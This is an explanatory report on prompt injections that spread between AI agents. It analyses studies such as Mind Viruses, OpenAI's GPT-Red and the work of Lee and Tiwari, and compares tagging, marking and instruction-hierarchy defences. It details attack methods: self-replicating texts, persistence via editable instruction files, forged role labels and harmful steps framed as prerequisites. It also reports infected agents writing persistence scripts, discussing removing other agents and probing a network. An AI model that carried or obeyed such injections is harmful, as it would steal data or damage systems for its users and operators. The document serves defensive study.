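| Software | MCP Toolbox, which connects agents to databases | Bulk Export MCP |
| Flaw | A redirect could make the server contact internal addresses | An attacker could insert data into a database query |
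| Severity | 8 out of 10 | 2.7 out of 10 |
| Status | Fixed in version 1.5.0 | Fixed in September 2026 |

Both are kinds of server flaw that existed long before language models. Google's repair makes the server reject unsafe addresses, which blocks the harmful last step, but it doesn't stop one agent from trusting a request from another. The two reported repairs are therefore not evidence that the relay itself has been fixed. For the other four organisations, the accounts include an acknowledgement but no repair. They also give no success rates or numbers of hops.

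Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec has also studied attacks on MCP and disagrees with Mohiuddin's description. According to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*, he considers the attack a form of prompt injection. Judging by the two flaws with published details, he seems right about the mechanism. The new name may still be useful because it draws attention to the point where a request passes between systems and nobody checks who originally made it.

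### Attacks outside the laboratory

The news and vendor reports on these products up to 7 October 2026 contain no confirmed case of criminals spreading injected instructions from agent to agent, whether the instructions copy themselves or one agent relays a single order to the next. Smith says Måløy's report on the Word attack contains no public evidence that anyone has used the attack against real organisations.

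Prompt injection against single agents occurs outside research. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) describes how a malicious contribution on the code-sharing site GitHub hijacked Amazon Q, a coding assistant, with an order to wipe the user's files and cloud resources. The article doesn't describe the order spreading to other agents.

Companies also use the technique for marketing. Microsoft found more than 50 different hidden instructions from 31 companies in 14 industries, placed behind buttons that offer to summarise a page with AI. The instructions tell the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. They can influence the assistant's later advice, but they stay in that assistant's memory.

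Attempted prompt injections appear to be increasing. SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta* cites an April 2026 Google study that searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found pranks and attempts to manipulate search rankings or steal data. Malicious attempts rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but that figure doesn't measure how many there were or whether any succeeded. Google's Chrome team also warns developers that such attacks are becoming more common on the web, according to Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns*. SC Media's article, which is from a sponsored section, still calls the threat "mostly theory" because the best-known examples are researchers' demonstrations.

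Attackers may have little reason to infect a whole team when a single agent is enough. Help Net Security summarises Noma Security's analysis of hundreds of popular MCP servers and add-on skills for agents. The analysis found that half of the servers that can communicate with the outside also take in untrusted content and have access to sensitive data. An attacker needs three agents to combine these abilities in the purchasing pipeline, but an agent connected to one of these servers would already have all of them.

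Attacks could also have gone unnoticed. Infobae's *El nuevo peligro de la IA* (2026) reports that researchers warn relayed attacks are especially hard to detect, since each agent may be doing exactly what its designers intended. After a theft from the purchasing pipeline, an investigator would have to compare the agents' messages with the text of the supplier's PDF to find out where the order came from.

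## Are stronger models more dangerous carriers?

A stronger model can be a more dangerous carrier because it makes fewer mistakes when it follows an injected instruction. But in tests from 2026, models differed widely in how often they followed such instructions, and their general ability predicted this poorly.

The concern goes back to Lee and Tiwari, who compared GPT-4o with the older and weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. They concluded that GPT-4o resists attacks more often but does more harm once compromised. Their success rates seem to contradict the first claim, because the attack succeeded less often on GPT-3.5. They therefore sorted the failed attempts by cause and found that the attack rarely failed because GPT-3.5 ignored it. More often, GPT-3.5 tried to follow the injected instructions but did so incorrectly.

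### Five kinds of failure

They used five categories, which the table below illustrates with invented cases from the purchasing pipeline.

| Category | What went wrong for the attacker | Purchasing example | More typical of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack ignored | The agent did its normal job | The document reader reports the prices and nothing else | GPT-4o |
| Mixed action | The agent applied the user's request to the injected text | The reader searches the hidden instructions for products and prices | GPT-3.5 |
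| Deformed infection | The agent copied the injected text incompletely | The reader's report contains the payload but not the order to copy it | GPT-3.5 |
| No action | The agent didn't act on the attack | The coder receives the records and writes no program | GPT-3.5 |
| Agent error | The agent malfunctioned | The database agent sends a query that the database can't process | GPT-3.5 |

Lee and Tiwari don't define "no action" or "agent error", so those two examples are guesses at what the terms cover. Both outcomes were especially common when GPT-3.5 had to copy the text onward.

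Mixed action, in which an agent treats hostile instructions as material to work on, is hard to classify as either a mistake or resistance. A pipeline's designer would want this behavior, even if it comes from confusion. Lee and Tiwari count it among the mistakes that GPT-4o makes less often than GPT-3.5. Counting it as resistance would make GPT-3.5 look more resistant than their summary suggests, but how much more is unclear from their text, which gives percentages only for ignored attacks.

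### What the 66% measures

According to those percentages, GPT-4o ignored 66% of self-replicating attacks and 54% of non-replicating ones, while GPT-3.5 ignored 9% and 20%. The sentence reads as if these were shares of all attacks, but they come from a chart of failure reasons and make more sense as shares of failed attempts.

If GPT-4o had ignored 66% of all self-replicating attacks, at most 34% could have succeeded, and even fewer would have succeeded against GPT-3.5. That is hard to reconcile with Lee and Tiwari's defence tests, which suggest that undefended attacks usually succeeded.

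As a share of failures, the same 66% is a much more modest result. The next table uses hypothetical success rates for the self-replicating attack of 80% on GPT-4o and 50% on GPT-3.5.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds (invented) | 80% | 50% |
| Model ignores the attack | 13.2% | 4.5% |
| Attack fails for another reason | 6.8% | 45.5% |
| Success rate among attacks not ignored | 92% | 52% |

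At these rates, GPT-4o would ignore about one attack in eight, which is still more than GPT-3.5, but the comparison depends on the true success rates. Among failed self-replicating attacks, GPT-4o ignored 66% and GPT-3.5 ignored 9%. GPT-4o therefore ignored more of these attacks overall unless they failed more than about 7.3 times as often on GPT-3.5. For non-replicating attacks the threshold is only 2.7 times, so the comparison is less certain.

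The claim that GPT-4o carries out an attack more precisely is better supported. Only 34% of its failures with the self-replicating text were due to something other than ignoring the attack, compared with 91% for GPT-3.5. GPT-4o also failed less often overall, so it must have botched fewer attacks, whatever the exact rates were.

The same comparison holds if the percentages do refer to all attacks, since GPT-4o would then have carried out at most 34% of them incorrectly and GPT-3.5 at least 57%. Either way, GPT-4o was the more precise carrier, as long as mixed action counts as a mistake. The evidence doesn't support the impression that GPT-4o resisted two out of three attacks.

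These results are also for whole teams. An attempt can fail at any agent in the chain, so the percentages don't give the chance that a single agent ignores an injection.

### The chance of obeying and the chance of getting it right

An agent obeys the injected text with probability o and, if it obeys, copies the text and acts on it correctly with probability c. The infection therefore gets through one hop with probability o × c, and through n independent hops with probability (o × c)ⁿ.

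The following numbers are invented. The last column shows the stronger model after its developer has trained it to obey injected text much less often.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model | Stronger model, better trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of obeying (o) | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Chance of copying and acting correctly (c) | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| One hop | 45% | 57% | 4.75% |
| Three independent hops | 9% | 19% | 0.01% |
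| Three hops, if a text that works on one agent works on all | 11% | 51% | 4% |

The stronger model obeys injected instructions a third less often than the weaker one, yet the infection is twice as likely to survive three hops with the stronger model, because the weaker model spoils half the copies. If the stronger model's obedience rate drops to 0.05, it becomes the less dangerous carrier. Its accurate copying then hardly matters, and the infection survives three hops about once in 9,300 attempts.

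With these numbers, the two models are equally good carriers when the stronger one obeys 47% of the time, since 0.47 × 0.95 ≈ 0.45. In general, the stronger model is the worse carrier if

o(strong) / o(weak) > c(weak) / c(strong).

The last row of the table assumes that three agents on the same model either all obey a text or all ignore it, instead of treating their responses as independent. The chance of obeying then counts only once, though each agent can still make an error when copying the text. This raises the risk for the better-trained model from 0.01% to 4%. An attacker who can test many texts in advance would look for the ones that work.

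The weaker model in the example could become a much better carrier, because c can rise from 0.5 towards 1. A model that already gets 95% of its copies right can gain very little. Lee and Tiwari's argument was therefore stronger in 2024, when GPT-3.5 garbled much of what it tried to copy, than it is for newer models. In the chain of coding agents that Fu and colleagues tested, even GPT-5.4-mini completed all five hops. Once small models copy reliably, carriers must differ mainly in how often they obey the injected instructions.

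Triedman and colleagues found some evidence of the same effect in older models. Gemini 1.5 Flash ran the attacker's code less often than the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro in every setup that used both. Neither model ever refused a direct request, so Flash's lower rate probably came more from mistakes than from caution. Neither of the two OpenAI models consistently ran the code more often than the other.

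### A harmful idea in a coding team

Papadopoulos and colleagues compared newer models in *Mind Viruses*, using texts that a language model had evolved so that they would spread. All four researchers wrote the paper at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, so the Claude results come from the company that makes Claude.

In the coding team, six agents took subtasks from a shared queue, and each had 30 turns. The infected agent tried to win the others over to one of four beliefs. Two were mostly benign (concern for whales and for the welfare of AI systems), and two were harmful (the dominance of one country and the dominance of AI over people). At the end, a language model read each agent's memory file and scored it from 0 to 3. An agent counted as infected only if its file scored 3, which required the file to advocate the belief.

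| Model | Belief in AI dominance |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Spread |
| Qwen 3.5 32B | Spread |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Spread |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Didn't spread |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Didn't spread |
| GPT-5.4 | Didn't spread |

The benign beliefs spread much more widely. DeepSeek was an exception with AI welfare because its agents didn't write the belief to memory, which Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute mainly to a lack of ability. The count probably stayed low because the chance c was low, even though the chance o was high.

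They suggest that more capable models may be less susceptible to harmful texts, but note that the models also differ in other ways. Haiku, Anthropic's small, fast model, resisted the harmful belief as fully as Sonnet did, so the developer's training could explain the results in the table at least as well as capability.

In teams running on Gemini 3 Flash, some infected agents wrote scripts to preserve the belief on the shared machine, and others discussed isolating or removing agents that hadn't joined. In one of 20 trials, an agent probed the network. The infected agents could still write working code, so the infection redirected their abilities, whereas the most efficient adversarial strings disable them.

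### Agents that forget between conversations

Papadopoulos and colleagues also built a chain in which two agents at a time exchange messages, each on its own isolated computer. After each conversation the software wipes the agent's context, so the infection survives only if the agent has written it to a file. Every time an agent starts, the software loads the file SOUL.md into its instructions, and the agent can edit this file. The researchers copied this layout from OpenClaw, the open-source assistant that *AgentWorm* attacked.

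Following every newly infected agent would have required an exponentially growing number of conversations, so the researchers ran a fixed number at each hop and divided them among the agents infected at the previous hop. The infection rate for each hop is the share of its conversations in which the other agent became infected.

They first ran the beliefs through chains of up to ten hops. Some texts kept spreading at the same rate while the belief faded, because each agent retold the belief in its own words and blended it with its original instructions. A text about AI dominance ended up as little more than advice to be resourceful. The evolutionary search solved this with texts that demand a word-for-word copy, the same solution Lee and Tiwari wrote by hand.

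A second set of texts contained an order to do something:

- create a file that advertises a cryptocurrency;
- secretly change the software that records code changes, so that it marks every file;
- delete files from the user's home folder;
- run an installation program from an unknown source.

For all four, the search found versions that spread among agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 and on Gemini 3 Flash. The infection rate dropped slightly at the second hop and then stayed nearly constant. Some agents inspected the installation program before running it, so the action happened less often than the infection. An attempt to evolve a text that steals secrets, the closest match to the theft of the purchase records, failed completely on Haiku and had some success on Gemini.

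### Why the file matters

The chain shows how much getting into an agent's own instructions helps an infection spread. When a hop failed, the researchers recorded whether the cause was the carrier, which might never mention the text, or the next agent, which might refuse it.

| Where the carrier held the text | Share of infected agents | Next agent infected | Carrier didn't pass it on | Next agent resisted |
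|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, infected by the researchers | Not applicable | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| SOUL.md | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Another file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Carriers with the text in SOUL.md infected the next agent about three times as often as carriers with the text in another file. Most of that gap arises because carriers with the text in an ordinary file often missed or dismissed it when they restarted. Counting only the hops in which the carrier passed the text on, the success rates are 71% for SOUL.md and 55% for other files.

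At a rate of 55%, the infection grows only if each agent meets about two or more others, so it would fade quickly in a straight chain.

In the purchasing pipeline, the operator writes the standing instructions and the agents can't change them, which would block the most effective route in this experiment. Agents that keep editable notes about how they should work would lack this protection, much like the coding agent in *GitInject*, whose configuration file an attacker could change.

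### Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in the chain

Papadopoulos and colleagues then tested the texts that contained orders on other models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 didn't spread them at all. The first agent, which had the injected text in its own SOUL.md, refused to follow it, deleted it and warned the next agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, but less so when its SOUL.md was almost empty. GPT-5.4 was roughly as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5.

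The paper concludes that capability alone is a poor predictor of whether a model will be a dangerous carrier, citing GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek as exceptions to the pattern. A likely reason is that resistance here depended on recognising self-replicating text. Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to self-replication itself, and in one exchange Gemini explained that passing on such a text would be unsafe even if its payload were harmless. The search found no text with a harmless action that would spread on Sonnet.

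GPT-5.4 rejected the belief in AI dominance in the coding team, but it passed on the orders in the chain. The evolved texts presented the orders as useful, for example by describing deleting files as routine tidying. A model trained to refuse harmful ideas may have no reason to refuse a chore that seems helpful. Similarly, GPT-4o refused to run malicious code on request but ran it to get around a false error message.

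Several features of the comparison limit what it shows about other models:

- The search optimised the texts for Claude Haiku 4.5, and Haiku's rate is therefore probably high compared with models it wasn't aimed at. GPT-5.4 matched that rate without any such tuning and might do worse against texts written for it.
- The result for Sonnet is stronger, because the researchers did try to tune texts against it. They used one simple method, however, and they work for or with the company that makes the model.
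- The agents started in a nearly empty workspace with little to do. When agents had coding tasks, the infection spread less, mostly because a carrier turned to its leftover task files and forgot to pass the text on.

Anthropic's connection to the paper is less of a concern because one of its own models, Haiku, was among the more susceptible in the chain, and because the researchers published their code and transcripts. They also found that a short warning in an agent's instructions stopped nearly all spread, so a model's rate in the chain depends partly on its instructions.

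### Training against an automated attacker

OpenAI has tried to directly lower the chance that a model obeys an injection. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a language model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models. GPT-Red sends an injection, observes how the target responds and revises its attempt. During training it played against a group of defending models that were also learning. GPT-Red earned a reward when an injection worked, and the defenders earned one for resisting it and still finishing the user's task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks.

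Each practice scenario specified which text GPT-Red could control, such as part of a file, a web page banner, an email body or a tool's output. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's injections to train GPT-5.6. The company keeps GPT-Red for internal use.

All of the following figures are OpenAI's claims about its own models:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Hardest benchmark for direct injections | GPT-5.6 Sol failed one sixth as often as OpenAI's best production model of four months earlier |
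| A type of direct injection that an early GPT-Red discovered | Success rate fell from over 95% on GPT-5.1 to under 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol |
| GPT-Red's direct injections | GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% |
| Several benchmarks for indirect injections in developer tools and browsing | GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 97% |

The 0.05% is the least relevant number to prompt infection because it covers direct injections, while an infection starts with text in a document and spreads through other agents' messages. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports figures for indirect injections from OpenAI's update of 3 August. Indirect injections succeeded in 3.77% of attempts on Sol, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna, the three versions of GPT-5.6. For Sol, the indirect rate is about 75 times the direct one.

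Suppose all three agents in the purchasing pipeline ran on Sol and obeyed injected text 3.77% of the time. If their responses were independent, a single PDF would take over all three about once in 19,000 attempts. If text that works on one copy of Sol works on every copy, that could happen as often as once in 27 attempts. An attacker can also try repeatedly, and 20 independent attempts would have a 54% chance of hijacking the first agent at least once. TechRepublic rightly warns that the published percentages describe OpenAI's test environments and don't give the probability of a real breach.

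GPT-Red also supplied the attacks for these tests, although OpenAI ran them in environments it had kept out of training. A model trained on one attacker's methods should do well against that attacker, but outside attackers may use other methods. The benchmarks that GPT-Red didn't write partly test for this, but OpenAI chose those too.

OpenAI reports that the training left the models' general abilities unchanged and didn't make them refuse more legitimate requests. If that holds outside OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 is a real example of the last column in the invented table, where o falls sharply and c stays the same. That would also explain why capability predicted so little in the *Mind Viruses* chain, since a developer can make a model less obedient to injected text without changing its other abilities.

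Stronger models also make stronger attackers. OpenAI had GPT-Red and human testers attack GPT-5.1 with indirect injections in scenarios that GPT-Red hadn't trained on. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%. GPT-Red had also broken nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5. A company that compares the carriers in its pipeline using handwritten injections may therefore be testing them against the weaker kind of attack.

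### Injections that copy themselves

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that this kind of automated attack had produced injections that make an agent repeat them. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) dates the discovery to 27 June. GPT-Red was looking for such injections because OpenAI had given it an extra goal, to make the model repeat the injection in a public output channel, according to the company's explanation quoted in CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026).

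In the simplest case, a user asked an assistant to answer an email about a training appointment. The email contained a rule that led the assistant to quote the whole message in its reply, which passed the injection to whoever read it next. Antipov (2026), in *Prompt injection научилась размножаться через письма, файлы и комментарии к коду*, describes other versions that spread through files and code comments, some disguised as system warnings or notes from an earlier session. One made an agent delete work reports before it wrote the injected text into a file. Another led an agent to remove a security check from a software build script.

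According to CBINEWS, a GPT-Red-style attacker based on GPT-5.4-mini found the disclosed email and file attacks, which worked on models also based on GPT-5.4-mini. The larger GPT-5.5 was vulnerable to an attack in the workplace chat program Slack, which another GPT-5.5 had found. This attack used a series of messages that each looked relevant to move the agent away from the user's task step by step. The accounts don't include the attempts that failed on either model, so it's unclear whether the stronger model needed a more elaborate attack.

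OpenAI observed no effects outside simulated tool calls, and Cross points out that its examples show one agent reproducing an injection, not a chain of agents. The examples are evidence that GPT-5.5 can act as a carrier, but they include no rate for o or c. OpenAI has now added self-replication to GPT-Red's training goals and expects its future models to resist self-replicating injections better, but the accounts of the disclosure include no measurement of how often GPT-5.6 copies an injection onward.

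## Does labelling each message with its sender stop the spread?

Labelling alone barely slowed the infection. Lee and Tiwari put the sending agent's name before each message, a method they call LLM tagging, and the attack succeeded only 5% less often. Tagging worked much better when combined with an older defence, and one such combination stopped every attack. However, Lee and Tiwari had already bypassed one of the two defences in that combination by revising the attack.

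Without a tag, an agent may receive another agent's message in the same form as a request from the user. The database agent in the purchasing pipeline, for example, might not know whether a request for the supplier accounts came from the manager or the document reader. The tag should remove this confusion by identifying the sender.

### Defences made of words

Lee and Tiwari compared tagging with older defences that also change only the text an agent reads. These defences are all easy to try because an operator can add them without retraining the model or restricting its tools.

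| Defence | What the operator adds | What the agent should gain |
|---|---|---|
| LLM tagging | The sending agent's name before its message | It can tell a colleague's message from the user's request |
| Delimiting | Fixed characters before and after untrusted text | It knows where that text begins and ends |
| Random enclosure | A random sequence before and after untrusted text | The same, with boundaries an attacker can't guess |
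| Sandwiching | The user's request again, after the untrusted text | The real task is the last thing it reads |
| Instruction defence | A warning that some text may try to change its instructions | A rule for dealing with such text |
| Marking | A special character throughout the untrusted text | Every part of that text shows where it came from |

An attacker who knows the delimiters can include the closing one in a document, so that whatever follows seems to lie outside the boundary. Random enclosure prevents this. But neither delimiting nor random enclosure helps if a model identifies the text as enclosed and follows the instructions in it anyway, which may be why delimiters failed in Wang's relay between two agents.

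### What the tests found

Lee and Tiwari found that some of the older defences let nearly all attacks through when used alone. Marking seemed to be the exception until they revised the attack to get around it.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Tagging alone | 5% fewer than without a defence |
| Marking alone, original attack | 0% |
| Marking alone, revised attack | 76% |
| Tagging and sandwiching | 16% |
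| Tagging and instruction defence | 3% |
| Tagging and marking | 0% |

The 5% reduction in attack success from tagging could be relative or in percentage points, but the difference hardly matters. If 90% of attacks succeeded without a defense, either 85.5% or 85% would succeed with tagging.

The 0% for tagging and marking is the most impressive figure in the table and the hardest to interpret. If the two defences worked independently, the pair should let through about

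0.95 × 0.76 = 72%

of the revised attacks. A result of 0% against the revised text would therefore mean that tagging and marking reinforce each other strongly. Against the original text, marking alone had already stopped everything, so a result of 0% for the pair would show nothing about what tagging adds. It is unclear which of the two texts the pair faced. Even the revised text was an answer to marking, and an attacker who knew about both defences would write for both.

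The order of the two best pairs could also be due to chance. If each pair faced 120 independent attempts, the number of user instructions that Lee and Tiwari prepared, a defence with a true failure rate of 2.5% would stop every attack one time in twenty. Two equally good defences would show a gap as large as the one between 0% and 3% about one time in eight.

An attack can also have a low overall success rate even if it succeeds often at each agent. The table shows the chance of success per agent that each result would imply for a chain with local messaging, assuming the chances are equal and independent.

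| Success of the whole attack | Chance per agent, team of three | Chance per agent, team of five |
|---|---|---|
| 76% | 91% | 95% |
| 16% | 54% | 69% |
| 3% | 31% | 50% |

If an attack succeeds only when all five agents in a team obey the injected text, a 3% success rate could mean that each agent obeys half the time. The purchase records would usually stay in the company, but an infected document reader could still report false prices. Tagging can't protect the document reader, because the supplier's PDF isn't a message from another agent.

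Lee and Tiwari don't report how much the defences reduce the agents' usefulness on ordinary tasks, which matters most for the instruction defence. If agents ignored all requests in each other's messages, they would resist the infection perfectly, but the database agent would never look up the reader's eleven products. Marking could cause a different problem if the coder copied the special characters into its program along with the prices. In tests of other defences against prompt injection, *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found none that combined high security, high usefulness and low delay.

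There seems to be no later study that uses LLM tagging as a baseline, and so no independent test of it on models newer than GPT-4o. *INFA-Guard* (2026), for example, compares its own defence against malicious messages that spread between agents with two other defences for agent teams, G-Safeguard and AgentSafe. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) correctly reports that tagging must be combined with another defence, such as marking or the instruction defence. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), another survey, makes a stronger claim. It says that the method, which it calls "LLM Labeling", significantly reduces the spread, and does not mention that condition.

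### Why a name does so little

A sender label shows an agent who wrote a message, but not how much authority the message has or whether its content came from someone else.

In the purchasing pipeline, the tag on the infected report would correctly read "document reader", because the reader did write the message. But the tag wouldn't show that the reader copied the hostile instruction from the supplier's PDF. Cryptographic signing, which proves that a message comes from the agent it names, would have the same limit, because the infected reader's signature would be genuine.

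The database agent's job is to answer the reader's requests, so knowing that a message comes from the reader also gives it no reason to refuse. An order gains authority when a colleague repeats it, and the tag might even help the attacker by adding to that authority.

The instruction defence can supply part of what the sender's name leaves out, by adding a rule that the agent can apply to the label. The label identifies the message as coming from the reader, and the rule instructs the database agent not to let such text change its own instructions. Neither is much use without the other, since a rule about untrusted text doesn't help an agent that can't tell which text it covers. This probably explains why the pair did so much better than tagging alone. The warning may provide most of the protection, as it did in Papadopoulos and colleagues' chain.

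Marking labels the whole message rather than only its start. With only a tag at the top, injected text further down can pose as a new message from the user, whereas marked text looks different throughout. Sandwiching reminds the agent of its task, which helps if the injected text works by distraction, but it gives no information about the sender. Of the three pairs, the one with sandwiching was the weakest.

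These explanations are guesses based on how the defences work. Testing them would require running the same attack against each pair of defences and against each defence alone, then running a new attack designed to beat the pair.

### Twelve defences and an attacker who knows them

Lee and Tiwari had adapted an attack to marking. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) did this systematically for twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences.

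The adapted attacks all repeat the same loop, in which the attacker tries a batch of texts on the defended model, scores the results and uses the best texts to write the next batch. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop with a language model that learned from its scores, with an evolutionary search in which a model rewrote the texts, and with a gradient method. They also held a competition with more than 500 people. They gave the attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to find out whether a defence could hold, not how much computing power it would take to break it.

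Two of the twelve defences, sandwiching and spotlighting, are closely related to those in Lee and Tiwari's test. Spotlighting is the family of methods that includes delimiting and marking. The researchers tested both defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools while reading text with planted injections. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but attacks found by the evolutionary search succeeded over 95% of the time against both defences. Participants in the competition found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching.

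One of the texts that got past sandwiching presented the harmful act as a step the agent had to finish before doing the user's task. Repeating the user's request doesn't help against such a text, because the harmful act appears to serve that request. In the purchasing pipeline, an infected report could present the supplier accounts as necessary for the comparison, and a database agent that remembered its task might still hand them over.

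Defences that developers had trained into a model or built around it also failed.

| Defence | How it works | Success of the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and sandwiching | Change the text the agent reads | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | A separate detector screens the text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate detector screens the text | 71% |
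| MELON | Runs the agent a second time with a harmless request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the method |

MetaSecAlign had let through only 2% of the fixed attacks on AgentDojo. Combining several detectors didn't solve the problem either, which is a reason to be careful about judging pairs of defences by their results against old attacks. On a selected subset of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

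It is debatable how much this matters for prompt infection. Nasr and colleagues tested neither LLM tagging nor agents that pass messages to each other. They describe spotlighting as putting special delimiters around trusted text, so what they tested is closer to delimiting than to marking. Infecting a team is also harder than hijacking one agent. An attacker who sends a supplier's PDF gets no score after each attempt and may get only one attempt.

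The attacker, however, needs to find a working text only once, can practise on a private copy of the pipeline, and benefits if all the agents share one model and one defence. Defences that pair tagging with another method are therefore best regarded as untested against a determined attacker. Nasr and colleagues didn't break these pairs, but they did break sandwiching and spotlighting, which had also looked strong against fixed attacks.

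### Training models to rank instructions

Labels identify each message's sender, but the model still has to determine how much weight to give that sender's instructions. Since 2024, developers have tried to address this by training models to rank instructions by source.

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares a language model to an operating system that runs every instruction in kernel mode, which gives unrestricted access to the machine. Operating systems solved this problem with levels of privilege, and the paper proposes the same for models. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the more privileged source.

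According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the 2024 method ranked instructions in three levels. It trained GPT-3.5 on invented conflicts, first by having it imitate example answers and then by using rewards based on human preferences. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) describes this training as teaching the model to follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is compatible with the higher ones and to ignore it if it conflicts with them.

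Under this rule, the model may follow the instruction in the supplier's price list to add 20% tax, because that fits the manager's request, but it should ignore the order to understate every price. The rule is harder to apply to an instruction that only seems compatible with the request. A false error message that offers another way to open a file, like those Triedman and colleagues used, doesn't appear to conflict with the user's wishes, and neither does a harmful step presented as a prerequisite.

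Later work has mostly changed the training examples and the number of levels. The Gravity-Weighted paper reported in June 2026 that no published recipe had gone beyond three or four levels, and it trains five. It also makes violations near the top of the ranking count for more than violations near the bottom. More levels mean more kinds of conflict to train on. With k levels, the number of pairs that can conflict is

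k(k − 1)/2,

which is 3 for three levels, 6 for four and 10 for five. A team in which each agent had its own rank would quickly need far more.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe an OpenAI training set for teaching models to rank instructions from four sources: system, developer, user and tool. They say such training is difficult because a model may break the ranking when it simply can't carry out the higher-ranked instruction, and it may learn to refuse too much as a shortcut. IH-Challenge therefore uses tasks whose answers a program can check, and hostile examples that the researchers generate during training.

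After this training, GPT-5-Mini followed the ranking 94.1% of the time on average across 16 benchmarks, up from 84.1%. Unsafe behaviour dropped from 6.6% to 0.7%, and the model lost little of its general ability. It also reached the top score on an internal test for injections into agents, but that test used fixed attacks, so Nasr and colleagues' caution about them applies. The method does generate hostile examples during training, which counts in its favour. Nasr and colleagues point out that in image recognition, only that kind of training gave models meaningful robustness, and only against the types of attack used in training.

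### What rank does another agent have?

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out the order of authority the company wants its models to follow. Fixed root rules come first, followed by the company's system messages, the developer, the user and default guidelines. Tool results and the model's own earlier messages have no authority. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, also from OpenAI, calls this scheme the Chain of Command.

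OpenAI defines five message roles (system, developer, user, assistant and tool), and none is for another agent. The application sets the role, so its developer has to choose which one the document reader's report will have when it reaches the database agent. The user role is an easy choice because it is also a catch-all for data that developers want to give the model.

| How the report arrives | Authority of an order inside it, under OpenAI's ranking |
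|---|---|
| As plain text in a user message | The same as an order from the user |
| As quoted text in a user message | None, unless a higher instruction grants it |
| As a tool result | None, unless a higher instruction grants it |

Adding the sender's name to a report doesn't change the report's message role, which is probably the best explanation for the weak result of tagging alone. If a framework delivers the reader's report as a user message, the role marks the text as coming from the user, while the tag labels it as coming from the reader. The model has been trained extensively on roles and has little reason to give the name more weight.

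*When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains why models learn to respect roles so strongly. Developers train them to do so directly, and in the recorded conversations in ordinary training data, models almost always obey instructions in privileged roles. The paper therefore treats correct role labels as a security requirement. A wrong label gives hostile text more influence than it would have with no label.

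Attackers can also forge the labels. *When Context Gets Root* cites an attack called ChatInject, which imitates the format of role labels inside a tool's output so that the output seems more privileged. When Nasr and colleagues attacked StruQ, a defence that trains a model to keep instructions and data apart, most of the successful texts impersonated a system-level message. A convincing forgery is more useful to an attacker when the model follows the ranking of senders more closely.

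Even with correct labels, the operator must decide how much authority to give the reader's messages. If the database agent gives the reader's report no authority, it has no reason to look up the eleven products. The operator can instruct it to answer the reader's requests, which OpenAI's ranking allows as a delegation of authority. That delegation may then also cover an injected request for the supplier accounts. A narrower instruction, such as one that allows only price look-ups for listed products, would restrict the attacker much more, but the operator has to anticipate what the team will need.

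Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* addresses teams of agents more directly, and authority depends on the direction a message travels. When one Claude model directs others, it counts as the operator or user of its subagents, so they should generally follow its orders. Their reports back to it are only "conversational inputs", like documents or tool results, and it should treat any instructions in them as information. Claude also doesn't have to follow instructions from agents it works alongside that don't act for the same people.

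This arrangement suits an orchestrator and its subagents better than it suits a straight chain. In the purchasing pipeline as first described, no agent directs the others, and the database agent receives requests from the agent before it. Whether those requests are orders or information depends on how the operator set up the conversation. Anthropic wants Claude to use judgment where roles are ambiguous, and says it will probably give more detailed guidance on multi-agent settings.

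Both documents set goals for training. OpenAI says its production models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and Anthropic says Claude's behaviour may fall short of the constitution.

A model that followed Anthropic's ranking exactly could still pass on an attack like the one Triedman and colleagues used. An orchestrator may treat their false error message purely as information and still act as if it were true. The code-running agent then receives the resulting order from its legitimate superior, labelled with the correct name and role.

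## Which other defences stop the spread, and what do they cost?

A one-paragraph warning in the agents' instructions stopped nearly all spread in the one study that tested it against attempts to defeat it. Narrow permissions don't stop the infection from spreading, but they limit the harm it can do. Repairing infected agents and signing messages also lowered attack rates, though in tests that resemble prompt infection less closely. There are far fewer measurements of how much these defences hinder ordinary work than of attack rates.

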